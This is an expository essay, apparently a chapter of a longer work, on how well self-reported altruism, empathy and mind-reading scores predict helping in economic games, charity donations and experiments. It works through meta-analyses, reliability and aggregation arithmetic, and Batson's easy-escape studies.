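*Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report* (Binder, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people's accounts of their own conduct match their choices in games. It pooled 22 online studies with 5,806 American and German participants, who completed three short scales on giving help, punishing people who exploit a group, and standing up to those in power. In six of the studies, 1,843 participants also played games. The design follows Campbell and Fiske's matrix, with three attributes each measured by two methods.

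Self-reported help-giving correlated at .27 with the amount people shared in the dictator game. Assuming a bivariate normal distribution, someone in the top half on the scale has about a 59% chance of being in the top half for sharing. Binder and colleagues report that a one-standard-deviation rise in help-giving multiplied the odds of sharing anything by five. That figure makes the link sound stronger than it is, since their model explained only about 9% of the variation in whether people shared and about 3% of the variation in how much the sharers gave.

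Self-reported moral courage predicted conduct almost as well. Binder and colleagues showed participants a powerful player who kept $9.40, took another $11.50 from other people and excluded some of them from any payout. Participants could send this player a message that everyone would see, but they risked losing their own payout. Moral courage correlated at .24 with sending the message.

The results for punishment were weak. In the public goods game, players could pay to fine someone who had contributed less than their share, and each dollar they spent cost the offender three. The punishment scale did not predict whether people did this, how much they spent, or whether they rejected the $2.90 offer. It did correlate at .19 with the lowest offer they said they would accept. Binder and colleagues suggest that people may not want to agree with the items because the items make punishers sound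 unpleasant. They also doubt that this kind of punishment is common outside the laboratory.

Each scale mostly predicted only its own kind of behaviour, which is good evidence of discriminant validity. But after Binder and colleagues allowed for measurement error, the three scales correlated with one another at .33 to .63, more strongly than any of them correlated with a game. Campbell and Fiske warned that measures can correlate in this way because they share a method.

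The .27 also needs a large caveat about the games. Binder and colleagues report that 1,594 of the 1,843 players knew the other players were fictitious and were told to act as if they were real. Only 743 earned money that depended on their choices, and the stakes never exceeded $1.25. For most players, then, sharing helped nobody, and for more than half it cost nothing. Much of the .27 may therefore reflect agreement between how people rate themselves and how they say they would share money.

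Hypothetical choices have some value as a measure. When Kosfeld and Sharafi (2023) tested survey questions on students in Tehran, hypothetical versions of the games predicted how people played the real ones, although the overall results were mixed. Binder and colleagues point out that such agreement could arise because someone who has just said they would share $4 may share $4 to be consistent.

Santiago, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Prosocial Behaviour*, compared four behavioural tasks and three self-report measures in 447 adults and found similarly uneven agreement. Only two of the tasks, the dictator game and Social Value Orientation, were significantly associated with self-reported empathic concern and with a measure of fairness and reciprocity. In Social Value Orientation, people choose repeatedly between ways of dividing money or points between themselves and someone else.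 Santiago and colleagues consider these two tasks the most promising.

With 447 people, a correlation of about .10 is statistically significant, so these associations may be weak. It would also be circular to choose a behavioural task because it agrees with questionnaires and then use it to show that questionnaires predict behaviour. If the other two tasks measured real helping, their failure to agree with the questionnaires would be evidence against the questionnaires.

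### How stable the games are

A person's choices in these games change over time. Binder and colleagues cite retest correlations of .57 to .63 over six weeks in one study, and .36 over 124 days in another. All of these are below the usual standard for tests used to assess individuals.

The less stable people's choices are, the less accurately any test can predict them, an effect called attenuation. Suppose an empathy questionnaire has a reliability of .80 and would correlate at .40 with generosity if researchers could measure both without error. If the game has a reliability of .60, about the six-week figure, the expected correlation is .28. If its reliability is .36, the expected correlation falls to .21. Even a perfect relation between empathy and generosity would produce correlations of only .69 and .54 at those two reliabilities.

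Retest figures drop partly because of chance and partly because people change. The distinction matters to someone studying how empathy and generosity are related. For a charity that wants to predict how volunteers will behave in four months, both causes make the prediction less accurate, so it should use the figure for the longer interval.

### Donations, emergencies and kidneys

Researchers can also record conduct outside a game. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (2023), Wang and Navarro-Martinez brought 440 people, mainly current and former students, to a laboratory on two days. At the end of the second session, they paid each participant €15 in notes and small coins. On the way out, participants crossed a square where a woman with a collection bucket asked them to give to a well-known charity, and about half gave nothing.

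A few days earlier, most of these people had played a version of the dictator game with about €5. The versions became steadily more like the square:

| Version of the game | Average gift | Correlation with donation in the square |
|---|---|---|
| Share with another participant | €1.38 | .21 |
| Give to a charity | €2.24 | .18 |
| Earn the money by typing, then give to the charity | €1.34 | .58 |
| Earn the money, then hand coins to a collector at the door | €1.21 | .65 |

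Having to earn the money made the biggest difference. Among people who were handed money by the researchers, 15% gave the charity nothing, compared with 47% of a separate group who had worked for it. How much people give from a windfall therefore seems to be a poor guide to how generous they are with their own money.

The correlation of .65 is very high for two separate acts, but by then the game was almost the same as the situation in the square, with a woman, a bucket and a similar charity. Some weeks later, the researchers emailed everyone a link about volunteering and recorded what they clicked. The more realistic games predicted these clicks no better than the standard game did. People were consistent about giving coins to collectors, but that may be a poor guide to whether they would volunteer their time.

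Charitable donations cost real money and reach a real recipient, but they also depend on how much money someone has and what they think of the charity. Someone may give generously to an animal shelter and never help a colleague. In Böckler and colleagues' two samples, gifts in the dictator game correlated at only .16 and .11 with donations to charities.

Staged emergencies come closer to what many people mean by helping. A researcher might have an actor collapse in a corridor and record who stops. Passers-by don't know they are being studied, so they have less reason to try to look good, and stopping takes time they may not have. But each person provides only one yes-or-no result, which may depend on whether they are late, alone or trained in first aid. The test is hard to repeat because a second collapse in the same corridor would look suspicious. The method also deceives people and may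 frighten them.

At the other extreme, researchers can use records of acts that require great personal sacrifice, such as donating a kidney to a stranger. The donor undergoes surgery and weeks of recovery. Hospital records confirm the donation, and hardly anyone would go through with it to make a good impression on researchers.

Such acts are too rare to tell ordinary people apart, however. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in 100,000 donates a kidney to a stranger, and that donors average one standard deviation higher than everyone else on an empathy scale. Even with this large difference between the groups, only about 4.5 in 100,000 people scoring two standard deviations above the mean would be donors. Donors must also be healthy enough for surgery, and they may differ from other people in religion or in having known someone with kidney failure. Comparing them with non-donors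 is known-group evidence, with the same weakness as comparing autistic and non-autistic people on the RMET.

Records of blood donation or volunteer shifts are a compromise. These acts involve less sacrifice, but many more people do them, and do them repeatedly.

### Why averaging many acts helps

Whether Isaac drives Ana to the hospital depends on his character, but also on whether he brought his car, what meetings he has and whether someone else offers first. Observing him once isn't enough to separate these influences. Over 20 occasions, the effects of circumstance largely cancel out, so how often he helps depends more on his general tendency.

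*Improving the measurement of prosociality through aggregation of game behavior* (Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel, 2022) compares measuring prosociality with a single game to grading students on one multiple-choice question. It gives the example of intelligence testing, where single items on the Stanford-Binet test correlate at about .15 with one another, short subtests at .30 to .40, and the two large groups of items at around .80.

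The gain follows from the formula for alpha. If any two helpful acts correlate at .22 on average, and a test correlates at .40 with the general tendency behind them, the expected results are:

| Number of acts averaged | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .22 | .19 |
| 5 | .59 | .31 |
| 10 | .74 | .34 |
| 20 | .85 | .37 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few acts, so even five observations are much better than one.

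Real data fit this arithmetic well. Haesevoets and colleagues describe an experiment with five games in which helping the group could cost the individual. Choices in a single game correlated at .14 on average with questionnaires on traits such as honesty and agreeableness, and the average over all five games correlated at .21. The formula also predicts .21, given that the games correlated at .31 with one another. When another group of participants played 16 versions of one game, the correlations with similar traits rose from an average of .16 to between .22 and .30.

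The same approach works for everyday conduct. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Navarro-Martínez and Wang tracked people's prosocial acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games barely predicted single acts, but predicted much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. The acts were still self-reported, though, because people reconstructed their own days.

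Averaging removes only errors that vary from one occasion to the next. If someone gives generously in every game because a researcher will see the result, 20 games will measure that habit very reliably. Twenty games in one afternoon are also played in the same mood and room. Observations should therefore be numerous and spread across different settings and dates.

### Whether there is one prosocial disposition

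A general average makes most sense if helpful acts have something in common, and the evidence suggests that they do, but not much. In the Norwegian games, one generous act only weakly predicted another. Haesevoets and colleagues found an average correlation of .31 across five games with a similar structure, which fell to .22 when they included the dictator and ultimatum games. If only a single tendency connected these choices, it would explain about a fifth to a third of the variation in a typical one. The rest would come from the situation and from chance.

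Böckler and colleagues argue for several dispositions. They used factor analysis to sort their 14 measures and found four groups:

- **altruistic**: giving in the dictator game, helping another player through a maze, and donating to charity
- **norm-based**: mostly paying to punish unfair players
- **strategic**: giving more when the other player can punish, and helping more when it is cheap
- **self-reported**: questionnaires on helpfulness, empathy and Machiavellianism

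In the first sample, people's scores on the four factors were unrelated, so someone who scored high on altruism could score low on self-reported prosociality.

Two of the factors have a weak basis. The norm-based one depends almost entirely on two very similar punishment games, and its third measure, returning favours in the maze, had a loading of only .20. The main strategic measure subtracts what people gave in the dictator game from what they gave under threat of punishment, so it is calculated partly from one of the altruism measures. The split between questionnaires and conduct is more convincing and matches the pattern Binder and colleagues found, though Böckler and colleagues did find some correlations between the two. They also could not tell whether the self-report factor is a real trait, such as a tendency to describe oneself favourably, or just an effect of using questionnaires.

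Prosocial behavior may also depend on different traits in different situations. Popov and Thielmann (2024), in *The core tendencies underlying prosocial behavior*, give the example of a coffee shop where customers serve themselves and nobody checks that they pay. They expected concern for others to matter most in situations like this, where people can exploit someone safely, and trust to matter most where the outcome depends on what others do. In their study, 2,479 people played six games for real money. Belief in other people's goodwill predicted choices in both games where they expected it to, but unconditional concern for others predicted choices in only one of the two games that allowed exploitation.

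Prosocial conduct probably reflects a weak general tendency and several more specific habits. High reliability after averaging does not prove that the measures reflect a single trait, just as the RMET's acceptable alpha does not prove that its items measure one ability. An average of giving, volunteering and punishing cheats can be reliable without describing how any particular person behaves.

### Rules for choosing

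The measure of conduct should use a different method from the test. A questionnaire should be checked against observed or recorded conduct, or at least against reports from other people. Self-reported helping is a different method from a picture test, but it still shows only what people say they do.

Helping should require the person to give up something they would rather keep, such as earned money, free time or comfort. Imaginary dollars and very small windfalls don't meet this condition. The sacrifice shouldn't be so large that almost nobody makes it, because the measure would then hardly distinguish between people.

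Researchers should observe conduct on several occasions over several weeks and in more than one setting. They should decide in advance how to combine the observations, and they should report how strongly the separate acts correlate. If the correlations are close to zero, it is better to predict each kind of act separately than to call their average "prosociality".

The researcher should also state who benefits and how. Sharing with a fictitious player benefits no one, and punishing a cheat may help a group while harming one of its members. If a charity visits care homes, the beneficiaries are the residents, and generosity to anonymous strangers is at best indirect evidence of prosocial conduct toward them.

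Such a charity could give its questionnaire to all applicants and take them all on for a three-month trial, regardless of score. Coordinators who haven't seen the scores would record who accepts the unpopular Sunday shifts, who turns up, and who stays with a confused or angry resident. The trial takes longer than a dictator game, but it measures the conduct the charity wants to predict.

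## Testing whether empathy scores predict helping

A three-month trial would show the care-home charity whether its questionnaire predicts how volunteers behave there. Psychologists have done many smaller checks of this kind, comparing people's empathy scores with how much they help. They have also run experiments that change how much empathy people feel, to see whether helping changes too. Someone who uses scores to choose volunteers needs to know whether high scorers help more, which these experiments may not show.

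### The early reviews

Eisenberg (2017), in *Antecedents, Correlates, and Sequelae of Children's Empathy-related and Prosocial Responding*, recalls that a 1982 meta-analysis by Underwood and Moore found no relation between empathy and prosocial behaviour. Eisenberg and Miller (1987), in *The Relation of Empathy to Prosocial and Related Behaviors*, re-examined the question, grouping studies according to how researchers had measured empathy. They found no link with prosocial behaviour for picture and story measures, but found one for nearly all the others, which included questionnaires, facial expressions and gestures, and bodily reactions.

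In a picture and story measure, a researcher shows a young child pictures, tells a short story about someone such as a boy who has lost his dog, and asks how the child feels. A child who says "sad" may feel sad, may be naming the boy's feeling, or may be guessing what the adult wants to hear. Lennon, Eisenberg and Carroll noted in *The relation between nonverbal indices of empathy and preschoolers' prosocial behavior* that most research on children's empathy and helping had used such measures, and that there was reason to doubt their validity. They recorded preschoolers' faces and gestures instead. When most studies share a poor measure, the average correlation they find can be close to zero even if empathy and helping are related.

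Eisenberg and Miller's review is good evidence of some relation between empathy and helping, but a weak basis for trusting any particular test. They counted any behaviour meant to benefit others as prosocial, even if the helper also gained. Questionnaires measure empathy as a trait, but the review found that helping was more closely related to empathy in a particular situation, according to Klimecki, Mayer and colleagues (2016) in *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*.

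### Empathy scores and choices in games

Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, pooled 770 studies that compared 51 personality traits with choices in six economic games. After correction for unreliability, the correlations ran from −.18 for sadism to .26 for Social Value Orientation. These are the results for empathy and some related traits, with the last column calculated from the observed correlations:

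| Trait | Samples | Observed *r* | Corrected *r* | Chance that a top-half scorer is in the top half for prosocial choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Value Orientation | 248 | .26 | .26 | 58% |
| Guilt proneness | 24 | .20 | .22 | 56% |
| Honesty-humility | 80 | .17 | .20 | 55% |
| Concern for others | 49 | .14 | .16 | 54% |
| Empathy | 48 | .11 | .12 | 54% |
| Altruism (as a self-described trait) | 31 | .11 | .11 | 54% |
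| Agreeableness | 128 | .10 | .12 | 53% |
| Emotional intelligence | 7 | .05 | .06 | 52% |

Across the 48 studies, which had 9,252 participants, empathy questionnaires predicted choices in games, with a 95% confidence interval of .08 to .15 for the corrected correlation. This relationship is so weak that a person's score is almost no help in predicting their choices. Honesty-humility, the tendency to treat people fairly even when one could safely exploit them, predicts these choices better, although its questionnaires don't measure feelings for others. Social Value Orientation is the strongest predictor, partly because the task that measures it closely resembles the games. The evidence on guilt proneness is narrow, because most studies of it looked only at whether people returned money in the trust game.

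The correlation also depends on the game. Empathy scores correlated at .15 with giving in the dictator game, where the other player is powerless, and at .13 with returning money in the trust game. They correlated at .08 with cooperation in social dilemmas, such as the public goods game, and at −.01 with accepting offers in the ultimatum game. This pattern makes sense if empathy matters most when one person fully controls another's outcome.

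The low correlations do not seem to be due to small or imaginary stakes. For empathy, as for most traits, Thielmann and colleagues found nearly the same correlation whether or not players could earn real money, though only six of the empathy samples involved imaginary money.

Averaging over many games would raise the correlation, but we should expect it to remain weak. Suppose that empathy scores correlate at .11 with each game and that one general tendency accounts for the correlations among the games. As more games are added, the correlation approaches a limit of .11 divided by the square root of the average correlation between games. That limit is .23 if the games correlate at .22, as in one of Haesevoets and colleagues' analyses, and .17 if they correlate at about .40, the figure that Thielmann and colleagues give.

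Individual studies sometimes find a stronger link between empathy scores and helping. In *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness* (2023), people who scored higher on empathic concern donated more to Doctors Without Borders. Those who scored higher on both concern and perspective-taking were also more willing to help someone they had just met. The paper describes the traits as increasing donations, but religion, income or the wish to appear generous could explain the correlation.

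### Empathy felt at the time

Empathy felt in the moment predicts helping better than general self-descriptions do. In Depow and colleagues' week-long study, questionnaire scores did not predict prosocial behaviour. But when participants had an opportunity to empathize, they were more likely to report a prosocial act in the same 15 minutes if they had empathized (*r* = .34). Participants reported both the empathy and the act themselves, in the same minute. Helping could also cause empathy, because someone who has just carried a neighbour's shopping may feel warmly towards her as a result.

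Results from the EmpaToM video task show how much such correlations can vary in small samples. *The good, the bad, and the cringy* (2026), which presents new versions of the task, reports a correlation of .36 between the strength of emotional responses to sad stories and prosociality among 60 people. With a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .12 to .56. In the paper's second experiment, with 55 people, the link was different.

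*Empathy and Prosocial Learning* reports three experiments, with 1,188 participants, on whether empathy helps people learn what is good for someone else. Participants repeatedly chose between two options and had to learn by trial and error which one more often earned a reward for a real person in need. An earlier study had found that people who said they deliberately imagine others' feelings learned faster on a stranger's behalf, but the new experiments did not replicate this. The researchers also tried to change how much empathy participants felt, but this had no effect on learning. When they combined all three experiments, however, participants who felt more concern at the time learned slightly better for the other person, as did those with higher trait concern.

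A weak correlation without a causal effect could mean that conscientious people both describe themselves as caring and pay attention during the task, or that the manipulation was too weak to change much. Which explanation is right hardly matters to a charity that only wants to predict who will make an effort to help a stranger, but it matters a lot to someone who claims that caring causes people to make that effort.

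### Batson's easy-escape experiments

Daniel Batson's laboratory ran the best-known experiments on this claim. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) sets out the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic emotion produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit the other person. The rival view, egoism, is that people always help in order to gain something for themselves, such as relief from the discomfort of watching someone suffer.

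Both views predict that people who feel empathy will help more. To make their predictions differ, Batson varied how easily people could leave. Someone who helps only to end their own discomfort could do that just as well by leaving, which hurts less than helping, but someone who wants the other person's suffering to stop can't achieve that by leaving.

In *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981), Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch another student, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks. The experiment then went as follows:

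1. The researchers led half the women to believe that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own, which was meant to produce high empathy. The others learned that she was very different.
2. They told half of each group that they would not have to watch any more shocks (easy escape). The rest would have to watch eight more if they did not help (difficult escape).
3. They offered each woman the chance to take Elaine's place and receive the remaining shocks herself.

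Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* gives the share of women in each condition who agreed to swap:

| | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |

(Themantic Education prints the last figure as 62%, but if each group had 11 women, seven of them would make 64%.)

When empathy was low, most women helped if they would otherwise have had to keep watching, and most left if they could, as egoism predicts. When empathy was high, nearly all helped even though they could leave. In-Mind's *Altruism* reports consistent results from more than half a dozen experiments with this logic. In a 1983 follow-up, Batson and colleagues compared people who felt distress with people who felt empathy. Among those who had to keep watching, the distressed people were more likely to help, presumably because helping was their only way to escape.

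The groups in the 1981 experiment were so small that one woman's decision changed a percentage by nine points. The difference between 18% and 91% is too large to be explained by group size, but its cause is still open to question. Women who learned that Elaine was like them may have liked her more or felt that they belonged to the same group, as well as feeling empathy.

The design also rules out only one selfish motive, the wish to stop watching. A woman who walks away from Elaine will still feel guilty, and she may expect to feel guiltier about abandoning someone she likes. A researcher could test for this motive by giving people a good excuse for not helping. If those who feel empathy then help much less, they were probably helping to avoid guilt. Others may help to avoid looking callous, and a researcher could test that by making the choice secret. Cialdini and colleagues (1997) proposed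 that people who feel concern for someone also see part of themselves in that person. Helping would then not be wholly selfless, and concern would be a sign of this overlap rather than the cause of the helping.

When judging a test, the left-hand column of the table matters more than this dispute about ultimate motives. Volunteers can nearly always stop coming, so a charity needs people who help when escape is easy. The experiments suggest that concern predicts this kind of helping and that distress does not, which supports Davis's decision to score the two separately. But Batson and his colleagues created the difference in empathy themselves, so they did not show that women who score high on a questionnaire would have taken Elaine's place.

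### Raising and lowering empathy

Klimecki and colleagues tested whether empathy affects how much real money people share. Fifty people first played a dictator game and gave away 42.6% of their money on average. They then watched 44 short documentary clips, half showing someone in distress, such as a helpless child in an orphanage, and half showing people in everyday activities. After each clip, they decided how much of a new sum to give to the person on screen. They gave 70.6% after the distressing clips and 31.0% after the others. People whose empathy rose more between the two kinds of clip also increased their giving more, and the rise in empathy explained about 41% of the variation in the rise in giving.

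The effect is large, but the clips differed in more than the empathy they evoked. A child in an orphanage needs money more than two people having a conversation do, and someone who felt nothing could still think it right to give the child more. Participants also rated their empathy after making all their choices, when they watched the clips again, so some may have inferred how much they felt from how much they had given. However, negative emotion no longer predicted giving once Klimecki and colleagues took empathy into account, which supports the empathy explanation.

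The participants had also completed the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which measures trait empathy. Their scores did not predict how much they gave in the ordinary game, after either the distressing or the neutral clips. This is weak evidence against a link, because a study of 50 people has only about an 18% chance of detecting a true correlation of .15. Still, the same people showed a big effect of felt empathy in the same session.

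Many other experiments manipulate empathy with written instructions. Before participants hear about someone in trouble, the researcher asks some of them to imagine how that person feels and others to remain objective. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, collected 177 results from 85 papers to find out which of these instructions does the work. The important comparisons were with people who received no such instructions. The differences below are in standard deviations of self-reported concern:

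| Comparison | Number of results | Difference in concern | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions, compared with "remain objective" | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| "Imagine how the person feels", compared with no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |
| "Imagine how the person feels", compared with "remain objective" | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |

Asking people to stay objective lowered their concern, but asking them to imagine the other person's feelings did not reliably raise it. A randomly chosen person who received no instructions would report more concern than one asked to stay objective about 62% of the time. A person asked to imagine the other's feelings would report more concern than one who received no instructions 52% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

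The 0.68 is probably too high. Adding the first two differences gives 0.53, and 84% of the 107 results were statistically significant, more than we would expect from studies of their size. Some researchers may have left weaker results unpublished. McAuliffe and colleagues tried nine ways of estimating the difference, most of them designed to correct for such bias, and got answers from 0.05 to 0.68. They settled on a medium-sized effect. (All the results rely on self-reports, and people who have just promised to be objective may not want to admit to tender feelings.)

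When the "high-empathy" group helps more than the group told to be objective, it is more likely that the objective group held its feelings back while the high-empathy group reacted normally than that extra empathy produced extra help. McAuliffe and colleagues infer that most people feel concern without prompting once they pay attention to someone in need. In one preregistered experiment, people with no instructions averaged 5.67 on a concern scale from 1 to 7, and even those who tried to be objective averaged 5.07. If nearly everyone feels concern for a person like Elaine, differences in concern can't explain much about who helps her.

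### Why an effect of feeling does not validate a score

Suppose Tomas scores 26 out of 28 on empathic concern and Ben scores 15. Each gives a stranger €3 out of €10. After a researcher shows them a film about a child in an orphanage, each gives the child €7. The film caused both of them to give €4 more, but their scores didn't predict who would give more, because they gave the same amount each time. An experiment can therefore show that a situation increases helping without showing that a test distinguishes more helpful people from less helpful ones.

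A trait score can predict helping through feeling only if high scorers feel more in the situation and people who feel more help more. If this is the only route from score to conduct, we can multiply the two correlations, as for the RMET. In Depow and Inzlicht's data, trait concern correlated at .37 with compassion in daily life. If compassion predicts helping as strongly as everyday empathy does (.34), the questionnaire should predict helping at .37 × .34, or about .13. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different kinds of analysis, but it is close to the .11 to .16 that Thielmann and colleagues found in games.

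Strong effects in experiments are consistent with weak correlations between questionnaire scores and helping, because felt empathy can be an important cause of helping even if people's general descriptions of themselves poorly predict who will feel it, for whom, and when. Conversely, a questionnaire could predict helping because dutiful people agree with its items, even if feeling played no part in what they did.

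### Empathy and aggression

If empathy restrains people from hurting others, low empathy scores should predict aggression. Vachon, Lynam and Johnson (2014), in *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression*, pooled 106 results from adults, including students, members of the public and criminals. The correlation between empathy and aggression was only −.11, which means that someone in the bottom half for empathy has about a 54% chance of being in the top half for aggression. The correlation was −.20 for verbal aggression, −.12 for physical and −.09 for sexual.

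This result surprised the researchers because many treatment programmes for violent offenders try to increase empathy. It does not prove that the programmes are useless, because whether increasing empathy reduces violence is a separate question from whether empathy scores predict it. Thinking about his victim might stop a man on a particular evening even if his questionnaire score is only weakly related to how violent he is. The result may also be partly due to flaws in the tests, since a manipulative person can easily claim to be disturbed by other people's misfortunes.

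Comparisons of offenders with other people show somewhat larger differences, mainly in cognitive empathy. *The relation between empathy and offending* (2014) pooled 38 studies with 6,631 participants and found that offenders scored 0.43 standard deviations lower than non-offenders on cognitive empathy but only 0.19 lower on affective empathy. In Shukla and Upadhyay's analysis of Machiavellianism, affective empathy had shown the stronger relation. One possible reason for the reversal is that some tests of cognitive empathy depend on vocabulary and reasoning, and offenders may have had less schooling. This is again known-group evidence, and being an offender involves much more than a lack of empathy.

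Even a strong negative correlation between empathy scores and aggression would not show that the scores measure prosocial disposition, because a person who has never harmed anyone may still never give up a free afternoon to help someone.

### Whether empathic people help fairly

Critics of empathy say that it affects who gets help as well as how much help people give. The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in *Against Empathy* (2016) that empathy works like a spotlight, focusing our concern on one person, often someone attractive or similar to ourselves, and leaving out everyone else. A high empathy score might therefore predict favouritism, even if it also predicts more help.

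Some experiments suggest that empathy can lead people to favor someone unfairly. McAuliffe and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues in which participants read about a needy person's plight and could then give her an unfair advantage. Those who had imagined her feelings were more likely to do so than those who had tried to stay objective. In another study, mock jurors felt more sympathy for a badly injured plaintiff than for a slightly injured one, and were more likely to hold the defendant liable, although the evidence against the defendant was the same.

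Favouring one needy person over others could look like kindness to someone who sees only the person being helped. Suppose a care home volunteer has three hours to spend among six residents. One tells a moving story about her late husband, and the volunteer stays with her for two hours, leaving 12 minutes for each of the others. A coordinator who watched only the first conversation would rate the volunteer very highly. Most of the studies that link empathy to helping have the same limitation. Elaine was the only person in need, and a dictator game has only one recipient, so participants could not favour one needy person over another.

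One reply is that the critics' objections apply to shared feeling rather than compassion. *The influence of role awareness, empathy induction and trait empathy* (2022) points out that people can share a feeling without feeling compassion. Bloom himself favours compassion guided by reason. He, Jordan and Amir found in 2016 that concern predicted prosocial choices but shared feeling did not. This supports using a scale like the IRI's empathic concern rather than one that measures how easily people catch emotions.

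The reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because concern is biased too. The 1995 experiment gave participants the same instructions that researchers use to manipulate concern. Concern also varied with who "Kayla" was, though her injury was always the same.

A second reply is that people can choose where to direct their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not in Our Genes*, Heyes distinguishes an automatic process, by which people catch others' feelings, from a controlled one, and argues that even the automatic process is learned. If so, people could learn to empathize more widely. McAuliffe and colleagues cite two research groups who found that compassion training increased help for people in distress.

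Learning can also narrow empathy. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four experiments in which 1,500 American adults did online tasks that linked their winnings to another person's feelings. According to Neuroscience News, people who earned money when a character was happy came to feel more empathy for that character and kept making sacrifices for the character after the payments stopped.

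Deliberate effort may not be enough to correct this, since McAuliffe and colleagues found that trying to imagine someone's feelings added little to the concern people already felt. In one analysis, it seemed to reduce concern for members of other groups, though they suspect this was a fluke. People seem better at reducing their concern than at increasing it. That could still help with fairness, because a volunteer who notices that she has a favourite can hold back a little.

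Empathy questionnaires do not show which of these things a person will do. An item about tender feelings for "people less fortunate than me" does not show which people the respondent has in mind. To find out, the charity could give each volunteer a limited number of hours and several residents to visit, including one charming resident and one who is lonely but rude. If high scorers gave more hours in total but spent most of them on the charming resident, the questionnaire would predict both helping and favouritism.

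## Testing whether mind-reading scores predict helping

In a 1982 meta-analysis, Underwood and Moore found a relation between prosocial behaviour and understanding other people's minds, but none between prosocial behaviour and empathy. Much of the later evidence comes from children, partly because theory-of-mind scores vary more among children than among adults. Many four-year-olds fail a false-belief task, whereas most adults get nearly everything right on the usual story tests.

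### Theory of mind and helping in children

*Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) pooled 76 studies of 6,432 children aged 2 to 12. Theory-of-mind scores correlated at .19 with prosocial behaviour, so a child in the top half on the test has about a 56% chance of being in the top half for prosocial behaviour. The correlation was similar for boys and girls, for tests about thoughts and tests about emotions, and for helping, cooperating and comforting. It was slightly stronger in children aged six and over.

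Two later meta-analyses of people aged 2 to 19 found that prosocial behaviour correlated .24 with theory of mind (24 studies, 16,265 participants) and .36 with empathy (29 studies, 23,304 participants). The difference may partly reflect measurement, so it doesn't establish that feeling matters more than understanding. Only the correlation with empathy varied with how researchers had measured prosocial behaviour. Researchers often measure children's empathy with questionnaires, and if the same child or parent also reports how helpful the child is, using the same method for both can raise the correlation. Theory-of-mind tests have right and wrong answers, so their correlation with prosocial behaviour is less vulnerable to this problem.

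Verbal ability could still explain part of the correlation that Imuta and colleagues found. Children who speak and understand well find theory-of-mind tasks easier, and their teachers may also see them as more cooperative. Suppose, using invented figures, that verbal ability correlates at .40 with theory-of-mind scores and at .25 with ratings of prosocial behaviour. It would then contribute .40 × .25 = .10, about half of the correlation.

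In some situations, children who understand other minds share less. In *The Curious Relation between Theory of Mind and Sharing*, Cowell, Samek and colleagues (2015) tested 98 children aged 3 to 5 in the Chicago area. Each child did a false-belief task with puppets, then received six stickers and could put some in a bag for an unnamed child who would not get to play. The experimenter turned away while the child decided.

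Children who passed the false-belief task gave away an average of 1.59 stickers, compared with 2.8 for those who failed. The difference, equivalent to a correlation of about −.35, remained after the researchers controlled for age. Cowell and colleagues suggest that children who can take another person's view also realise that nothing will happen to them if they keep the stickers. They contrast this with an earlier study in which preschoolers with better theory of mind made larger offers in a bargaining game similar to the ultimatum game. In that game, a child who could imagine the other's reaction had a selfish reason to offer more.

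This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Judging from the averages, only about a fifth of the children, or roughly 20, passed the false-belief task, and each child did it only once. The children who failed gave away close to three of their six stickers, which is about what they would have given if they were confused and divided the stickers at random. Cowell and colleagues think confusion is unlikely because they checked that each child knew which bag was which and repeated the instructions if not.

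### RMET scores and giving in adults

If affective empathy were the only link between the RMET and helping, the two would correlate at only about .03, on the figures used earlier. Lang, DeAngelo and Bongard (2018), in *Theory of Mind and General Intelligence in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested the relation directly and found a much stronger correlation. They recruited 140 students from three colleges in the north-eastern United States, who took the RMET online at least a week before coming to a laboratory, where 70 of them played the dictator game with $10. Each participant also played an ultimatum game, and a coin toss at the end determined which game counted towards their pay.

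| Amount given | Number of dictators | Average RMET score (out of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 8 | 25.3 |
| $1 | 9 | 25.4 |
| $2 | 3 | 29.3 |
| $3 | 12 | 26.6 |
| $4 | 11 | 28.9 |
| $5 | 25 | 28.4 |
| More than $5 | 2 | 29.5 |

Students who gave nothing scored about three points lower on the RMET than those who gave half. The relation remained statistically significant after Lang and colleagues controlled for sex, age, attitude to risk, general intelligence, field of study and the order of the games. In their simplest model, students who scored below 20 had a more than 30% probability of giving nothing, compared with under 10% for those who scored above 28.

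The figures in the table, together with the published spread of the scores, imply a correlation of about .36. With 70 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from .14 to .55. If the true correlation is .14, a student in the top half on the RMET has a 54% chance of being in the top half for giving, about the same as a student in the top half on an empathy questionnaire. If it is .55, the chance is 69%, and the RMET would be a far better predictor of generosity than any of the 51 personality traits that Thielmann and colleagues examined.

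The true correlation is probably in the lower part of the range. It would be surprising if scores on a test using photographs of eyes predicted giving better than Social Value Orientation (.26) or another generous act (.22 in the Norwegian games) does. Significant correlations from small studies also tend to be too large, because with 70 people a correlation must reach about .24 to be statistically significant. A study would need about 400 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .14.

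Most of the relation comes from the 17 students who gave $0 or $1. Among the 53 who gave at least $2, the correlation is about .16, with an interval from −.12 to .41. This is a large drop, although leaving out the least generous people would lower almost any correlation. RMET scores may therefore help to identify people who give almost nothing, but not to distinguish moderate from generous givers.

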